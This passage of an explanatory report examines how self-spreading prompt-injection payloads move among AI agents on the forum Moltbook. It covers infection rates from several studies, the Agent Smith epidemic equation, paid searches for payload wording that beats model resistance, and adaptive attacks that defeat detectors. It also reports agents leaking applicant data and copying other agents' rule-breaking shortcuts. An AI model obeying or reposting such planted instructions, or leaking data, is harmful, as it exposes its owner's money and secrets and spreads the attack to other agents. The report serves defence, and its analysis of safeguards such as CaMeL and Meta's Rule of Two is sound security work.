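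Each assistant infected in the first 15 time steps infected an average of 1.32 others with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.57 with GPT-OSS-120B, 1.59 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.12 with Kimi K2.6. For assistants infected in the next 15 steps, the averages fell to between 0.41 and 0.94. Each early average is based on only 19 to 30 assistants, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the Kimi figure. The researchers also arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor infect everyone trivially. The fall in R, the average number of others each infected assistant infects, is therefore more informative than its starting above 1.

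An average can hide large differences between agents. Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through later copies, to 22 of the 30 infections. A copy that reached the top of Moltbook's frozen "hot" list could also keep infecting readers in this way.

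This unevenness makes any one introduction more likely to fail. In the distribution fitted to the number of assistants that each one infected, the early average is 1.66. The standard formula for branching chains then gives a chain started by one infected agent in a large population about a 64% chance of dying out. If transmissions occurred at random with the same average for every agent, the chance would be about 33%. An attacker can overcome this by trying again, since ten independent starts have only about a 1% chance of all failing.

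Payloads also die out when agents fail to copy them. When the researchers removed the attacker's server, the assistants had to reproduce the payload themselves. In this version, tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the payload reached a second hop in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. It died out mainly because assistants left it out of the files they wrote. Paraphrasing was a smaller cause, although it had broken two of AgentWorm's chains. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also mentions EvoMal, a study of coding agents in which payloads in social posts never reached a second hop. That test is the closest of these to Moltbook, and it gives reason to doubt that agents will copy a payload from a feed as readily as from a shared file.

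Where a site bans duplicate posts, a word-for-word copy of a payload keeps every instruction but may get the account suspended, while a reworded copy may pass the check but lose the request to repost. It is unclear how strictly Moltbook applied its rule against duplicates in its early days. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days and found that 32.9% had the same title and body as another post. Moltbook may have introduced the rule later, or it may have checked only for repetition within one account.

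Differences between models affect an outbreak's start and its final size differently. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents run on a weak model that reposts the payload 10% of the time, and the other 900 never repost it. A post with 167 readers reaches about 17 of the weak agents, so R starts at 1.67 and the payload spreads. But it can never infect more than 100 agents, and R drops to 1 once 40 of them are infected. Using the forum's average compliance rate of 1% for every agent would give the correct starting R but greatly overstate the outbreak's final size.

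An attacker can also spend money to overcome a model's resistance. The researchers used an AI agent to search for wording that would reach a second hop in more than half of runs. Test runs cost $1.71 on GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 on GPT-5.6 Luna before the search succeeded. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after spending $58.97, when about 20% of runs reached a second hop. They conclude that stronger models make a working payload more expensive but don't rule it out, though for Grok 4.6 this is only a prediction.

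### The infection equation in Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted the mathematics of epidemics to AI agents two years before Moltbook opened. The simulated agents could interpret images, and each kept an album of images it had recently seen. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image.

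The attacker put one altered image in an agent's album. The researchers had optimized the image with changes people would hardly notice, so that an agent holding it would tend to choose it and then produce a harmful sentence. The agent's partner stored the image and could pass it on in a later round.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

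dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections, which require a carrier to meet a clean agent. It contains a division by 2 because only the half of the agents that ask questions can infect anyone. The second term counts carriers that recover. When c is small, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share grows only if β/2 is larger than γ, or

β > 2γ

The image keeps spreading if β > 2γ, which is the same condition as R₀ > 1. A carrier infects about β/2 others per round and stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects about R₀ = β/(2γ) others in total. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, R₀ is 4. The infected share then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%, where new infections and recoveries balance. If β is at most 2γ, the image eventually disappears, however many agents carried it at first.

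Above the threshold, the time to infect a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

"Agent Smith: A Single Image Can Jailbreak One Million Multimodal LLM Agents Exponentially Fast" reports a simulation of 256 agents running on the open model LLaVA-1.5, in which over 90% had produced the harmful sentence by about the 16th round. The paper is best known for a run with a million agents, nearly all of which were infected before the 32nd round. Although the abstract describes infecting one agent, the researchers started this run with 1,024 infected agents to save computation. By their formula, starting with one would have taken about 14 more rounds.

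The equation assumes that every agent meets a random partner every round and that β and γ stay constant. Agents on a forum don't meet regularly or in random pairs, and one post can reach hundreds of readers. Recovery carries over to feeds better, because an agent's album held only a few images and new ones pushed the infected image out, much as new posts push a payload off a feed. Shrinking the album from ten images to two delayed 90% infection from about round 17 or 18 to round 23. New content doesn't push a payload out of an agent's configuration files, so γ stays near zero until the owner cleans the files.

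Gu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about text payloads. They also tried written injections that told agents to spread harmful content, but those infected no agents. The spread they observed depended on an image optimized against the same models that the agents used.

### Later estimates

*AgentWorm* projects its laboratory results onto a network in which each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. It multiplies five by the attack success rate to estimate how many others each infected agent infects per cycle, which is 2.00 for the most resistant model, Kimi K2.5, and 4.20 for MiniMax M2.5. If owners clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, each infection lasts much longer than one cycle, and the paper's lifetime version of R₀ is between 21 and 32. About 95% of agents would then be infected at any time, even on Kimi K2.5.

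Faster cleaning has a limited effect because cleaned agents can catch the payload again. Even with half of all infected agents cleaned every cycle, the paper's formula leaves about 37% of agents infected on Kimi K2.5 and 58% on MiniMax M2.5. The projection assumes the five contacts, treats all agents as alike and ignores any decay of the payload. It shows what the measured success rates would imply in a busy group chat, but does not estimate R for a forum.

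Zerhoudi and colleagues did use data from Moltbook, and report R₀ values for mentions of 47 capabilities. They got 3.53 for "dual-use" subjects such as trading, 2.33 for harmless ones such as the programming language Python, and 1.26 for risky ones. Prompt injection, which 1,586 agents had mentioned, came out at 1.09. To get these numbers, they took f, the share of agents that had mentioned a subject among the 18,350 that had mentioned any of the capabilities, and calculated

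R₀ = 1/(1 − f)

This formula can't produce a value below 1. If one agent in 1,000 had mentioned injection, the result would be 1.001. The researchers acknowledge this and say that only the differences between subjects matter. They also counted mentions, so an agent that warned others about injection counts the same as one that obeyed a payload.

One of the researchers' checks undercuts the figure for risky subjects. They shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times, and the real pattern looked no more like spreading than the shuffled ones did. Agents could have brought up the same subject independently, perhaps because their owners had read the same news.

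The paper also claims that every R₀ would stay above 1 even if transmission fell by 70%. But under its own rule that R₀ falls in proportion to transmission, a 30% cut would lower R₀ for the risky subjects from 1.26 to 0.88. The paper's figure for dual-use subjects after a 30% cut, 2.01, matches the result of reducing f and reapplying the formula, which can never bring R₀ below 1. The claim that such spread resists suppression therefore follows from the method.

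### Whether an outbreak has happened

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that on such networks "a single malicious injection can propagate through the entire ecosystem". Most of what this requires existed in early 2026, including agents that woke on timers and could publish, and models that would copy a payload. But a worm with every component in place will still die out if it has an R of 0.1, meaning that each infected agent infects only 0.1 others on average.

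A payload would need an R₀ well above 1 to reach nearly every agent. If all agents were equally vulnerable and each infected agent reposted once, the standard epidemic formula gives a final infected share of about 18% for an R₀ of 1.1, 80% for 2 and 98% for 4. With 167 readers per post, an R₀ of 4 would require 2.4% of readers to comply and repost. That rate is plausible for weak models but not for the strongest ones, and real forums have a mix of the two.

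The largest known gathering of agents on a public site is hard to classify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions.

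Thousands of agents converging on an obscure wiki may be a sign of contagion, but Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab list other explanations. The agents might have received the same task material or found the site independently. If so, R could have been close to zero even with thousands of agents involved.

Wu and colleagues propose that such episodes begin with an "accidental mutation", in which an agent invents a forbidden shortcut without any attacker, and spread when other agents adopt it. To test adoption, they told agents to continue a task from a record in which another model had already begun breaking the rules. The agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The 40–95% rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same harm directly. They are probably too high for a feed, where an agent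 reads a stranger's post instead of continuing its own unfinished work. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

OpenAI found self-copying payloads, but only in its training environments. It disclosed them on September 25, 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). CBINEWS reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found them in June, while the company was training GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had made self-repetition in public output one of the attacker's goals. In the simplest case, an email asked the agent to answer in Spanish and quote the whole message in its reply, which passed the request on to the next reader.

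No public report through September 2026 confirms a self-sustaining outbreak on Moltbook or any other public agent feed. Smaller chains of infection could easily have gone unnoticed, since the public data don't show what agents fetched. Ten initial infections with an R of 0.5 would lead to about 20 infected agents in total, and their posts would have dropped off the list of newest posts within minutes.

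## Where the chain from post to harm can be cut

A post harms an owner only if the forum displays it, the agent's model follows its instructions, and the agent holds a tool or a secret that the payload can use. A worm also needs the agent to repost the payload. Breaking any one of these links stops the payload, but some links can be broken much more reliably than others.

### On the forum

Every post passes through Moltbook's servers before an agent can fetch it. A filter there would protect every agent, including those whose owners have taken no precautions. According to Zenity's *Moltbook agents ingest untrusted content that triggers real actions on real endpoints*, the site does not sanitize content. If a filter removed nine of every ten copies of a payload before any agent read them, the reproduction number would fall to a tenth of its value, which would end almost any outbreak.

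Filters also remove harmless posts. At the first week's pace of one post every five seconds, a filter that wrongly blocked one in 500 would delete about 35 harmless posts a day. Many of them would probably be security discussions that quote a payload.

Rate limits work best against a single operator. The campaign of January 31 published 1,884 posts in about three and a half hours. A limit of one post every half hour would have held its two accounts to about 16. But a worm can spread without any account posting quickly, because each infected agent posts from its own account.

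Duplicate detection works better against worms if it compares posts from different accounts. Comparing links as well as wording would also catch reworded posts that lead to the same file. However, agents often share the same news article for good reasons, so matching links can flag legitimate posts, and an attacker can vary the link too.

A forum could also show agents only posts from verified accounts. This would make bulk posting through spare accounts harder. On Moltbook, it would also hide posts from the 92.7% of registered accounts that the site doesn't list as verified. A worm would still get through, because it posts from its victims' accounts, and some of those would be verified.

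Agents can also warn each other, as some did under the wallet attack post that Zenity Labs described. Warnings are easy to post, but they are still text from strangers. An attacker can post a false warning, and a genuine one that quotes the payload exposes other agents to it again. It would be safer for agents to report posts to the forum, or for owners' software to load a shared list of blocked links, because a program would then act on the warning instead of a model. Attackers could still file false reports.

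### Filters and instructions around the model

Owners can add their own defences against injection, such as extra wording in the prompt, a model trained to resist injection, or a second model that screens incoming text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences of these kinds, including several against jailbreaks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence. In their search method, a language model proposed new versions of an attack, and a program scored them and kept the best for the next round. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

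Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results for those aimed at prompt injection in agents.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
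| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, with no obvious order to disobey. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also block ordinary messages.

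The attackers had plenty of computing power and useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. Someone posting on Moltbook would learn less from each attempt, but could practise on their own copy of OpenClaw with the same filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Many of the payloads on Moltbook are unsophisticated, with fake system tags and ready-made commands.

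The large developers have not disputed the finding. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the paper's 14 authors. Three weeks later, Meta called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, calls instructions alone a weak defence and advises that untrusted content should never be able to authorize a consequential action by itself. OpenAI still trains its models against automated attackers, so it still treats the model as one layer of protection. Nasr and colleagues hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences, but Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, doesn't expect any soon.

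### The model provider

A company that runs the model behind many agents receives all their prompts, so it could notice the same payload arriving from hundreds of accounts, a pattern no single owner can see. It could block the requests or suspend the accounts, and the agents would stop at their next heartbeat because they can't act without the model.

The owners who were suspended would be victims, not attackers, and would lose their assistants for every other task. Searching prompts for payloads also means searching the private data in those prompts.

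Suspending accounts doesn't stop agents that run a model on the owner's own computer. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, only the 100 on a weak model reposted the payload. If those 100 ran their model locally, a company could suspend the other 900 accounts and R would still start at 1.67. This is a realistic worry because the open models that people can run at home were generally more vulnerable in Gray Swan's tests. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can also suspend accounts, but each company then sees only part of the payload's traffic.

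### A reader without tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A planning model takes the owner's request and uses the tools, but never sees outside text. A reading model reads that text and has no tools. It stores its results under labels, so the planner can have the program display "summary 1" to the owner without seeing its contents. A payload may deceive the reading model, but that model can't send an email or make a payment.

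A prompt injection can still cause harm when one model plans the actions and a separate model reads the untrusted text. Suppose an owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, and a payload in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document to the attacker.

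Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL. As Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against the owner's policies. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter sends the document only if the owner already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the owner. The interpreter is ordinary code, so the wording of a post can't change how it applies the policies.

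CaMeL makes these checks while the plan is running. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check beforehand, which goes through every path the plan could take. One of their rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule rejects any plan that could make a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

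CaMeL's designers admit that owners have to write and maintain its policies, and that frequent approval requests wear people out. CaMeL also makes agents less capable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

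The biggest limitation for a forum agent is that it plans before it reads. It can follow a plan to fetch new posts, have the reading model draft a reply and publish it. It can't join a community because a post made that community sound interesting, unless the plan already included that option. This kind of restriction is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who propose several designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

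CaMeL also leaves a way for worms to spread. If the reading model drafts the reply, a payload can control its wording, and the agent may publish a copy of the payload. The owner's files and money would be safe, but the agent would still spread the payload to other agents. A policy against publishing text derived from outside posts would prevent this, but it would also block every genuine reply.

### When protected agents talk to each other

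Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its agents is protected. They asked three agents, each running on GPT-5.2 with its own CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that queried the database and the coordinating agent both treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

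The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it treated Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner.

The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

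These attacks weren't very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL is its design, which keeps untrusted text out of the instructions however the attack is worded. But the researchers ran the tests without any policies on data, so the results don't cover attacks that only try to change a value, such as Bob's address.

### What the agent can reach

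Most owners run nothing like CaMeL, but they can remove the things a payload would use. Meta offers a rule of thumb for this in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

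An agent that needs all three should act only with the approval of a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but "change things" also covers payments and deleted files, which is why Willison welcomed it.

An agent that takes part in Moltbook reads untrusted posts and can send information out, so the owner has to remove its access to sensitive data and accounts. The machine where it runs should have no wallet, email account or password. Irregular warns that a sandbox helps only if the owner keeps powerful credentials out of it. Irregular and OpenAI recommend credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. The drawback is that the agent knows very little about its owner.

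The rule protects an agent's owner better than it protects everyone else. An agent with no secrets can follow the rule and still repost a payload to thousands of other agents. Meta's diagram originally labelled the combination of A and C "safe". Willison, writing on Hacker News as simonw (2025, *New prompt injection papers*), objected that this combination can still cause harm. Someone who helped write the rule agreed, and said the team had changed the diagram and meant the rule as a minimum.

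Requiring approval works well for payments because they are rare and hard to reverse. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's private details, but needs confirmation for every booking or deposit. A spending limit can't replace approval. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

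Approval fails when people stop reading what they approve. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. An agent that wakes at night also has to wait until morning for approval. The approval request should show the recipient and amount directly from the payment tool, since a model that has read a payload could describe the payment misleadingly. As OpenAI points out, approving what an agent sends doesn't undo what it has already read.

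Owners can also limit outgoing traffic, for example by allowing the agent to contact only Moltbook and its model. This would have stopped visits to Zenity Labs' link, and it stops an agent from downloading a stranger's skill or sending a password to a stranger's server. But it also stops the agent from reading articles that others are discussing, and the agent can still publish secrets in a comment.

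### Files that carry a payload into the next session

Meta's rule applies to a single session, so an owner might let an agent read the forum in one session and pay bills in the next. The separation fails if the agent saves a payload in a file that the later session loads.

Zha and Wang designed a defence for this, called RTW-A. The agent's software, not the model, labels any file that contains outside text as tainted. It also treats the model as contaminated once the model has read such text. Two rules follow:

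Tainted file ∧ model would read it ∧ high-risk permissions ⇒ deny the read

Contaminated model ∧ high-risk action ⇒ deny, or require approval

High-risk actions include messaging other agents and writing to files that load automatically. A contaminated model may still summarize text or save ordinary files, but the software labels those files as tainted too.

In the tomato example, an agent reads the stranger's request on Monday and tries to save it in AGENTS.md. The write fails because only the owner can change configuration files, and only through a separate update. If the agent saves the request in an ordinary notes file instead, the software allows the write but labels the file. On Friday, the agent can read the labeled file only after giving up its high-risk permissions, so the request can't shape what it posts.

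Long-term memory needs a different rule, or the agent could never learn anything. The model can propose entries, but the software accepts only those that fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source and expire after a set time. For example, it could accept a date but would reject a sentence telling the agent how to end all its future posts.

Zha and Wang prove a theorem they call "No Persistent Worm Propagation". If the rules hold, no text that an attacker controls can complete the sequence of write, read and high-risk action, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof has two cases. When the text returns from a file, the software blocks the read. When it arrives directly from outside, as a forum post does, the software blocks the high-risk action that would follow.

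The theorem assumes that the software controls every route by which a model can read a file or take a high-risk action. It also assumes that labels survive restarts and stay with a file when someone renames it, that the starting files are clean, and that the model can never remove a label itself. Everything a contaminated model writes must also count as tainted.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because the rules forbid the steps a worm needs. Building software that meets the assumptions is the hard part. An agent with a command line can open a file in many ways, and missing one would break the guarantee. The proof also assumes that high-risk actions are blocked, but the design lets a person approve them, so a careless approval could complete the chain. Agents that have the defence do not protect those that lack it.

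Zha and Wang tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They don't report how much delay it added or how many harmless actions it refused. On Moltbook it would disrupt legitimate work considerably, because reading the feed contaminates the model and commenting sends a message to other agents. If the rules were applied strictly, an agent could read posts but would need approval for every reply.

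### Splitting an agent that reads a forum and pays bills

Suppose an owner wants an assistant that follows Moltbook and also pays the household's bills. A single agent that does both has all three of Meta's properties. A post could claim that an electricity company has changed its bank account, and the agent might save this and pay the wrong account a week later. The owner can divide the work between two agents on separate machines, or in separate sandboxes that share no files.

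| | Forum agent | Bill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Moltbook posts | Bills and the owner's list of suppliers |
| Holds | Its Moltbook key | Access to one payment account |
| Can contact | Moltbook and its model | The bank and its model |
| Starts | On a heartbeat | When a bill arrives |
| Keeps between sessions | Nothing | A log of payments |

Even if the post misleads the forum agent, the agent has no payment tool, no lasting file in which to save the false account number, and no way to open links to other sites. It could still vote for the post or repeat it, so the owner may also want to approve the agent's posts or limit it to one post a day.

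The split stops posts from reaching the payment tool, but bills are also untrusted text because anyone can send a fake one. The bill agent therefore needs a model without tools to read each bill and extract only the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. An ordinary program then looks up the supplier's account number in the owner's list and ignores any number printed on the bill.

Nikolaou and colleagues' payment rule also requires the amount to be trusted. The owner can enter the rent in advance, but the amount of an electricity bill comes from the bill itself, so the rule would block that payment until the owner confirms it. If a household gets ten bills a month and six are always for the same amount, the owner confirms the other four. A fake rent bill could still trigger a real payment to the landlord, so the program should pay each fixed bill only once a month.

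The two agents must not exchange messages. If the forum agent writes a daily summary, only the owner should be able to open it. A summary saved in the bill agent's folder would carry a stranger's text to the payment tool, as in the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. With the agents separated this way, no post can trigger a payment through the software, but the owner could still believe a false claim in the summary and change the supplier list by hand.

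The owner gives up some of the convenience that makes a personal assistant attractive. If someone on Moltbook mentions a cheaper electricity tariff, the forum agent can't check it against the household's bills, and the information never reaches the bill agent. To benefit, the owner has to notice the tariff in the summary, compare prices and switch supplier without the agents' help. The forum agent also can't follow other agents' links, remember last week's conversation or draw on its owner's experience when it talks to other agents.
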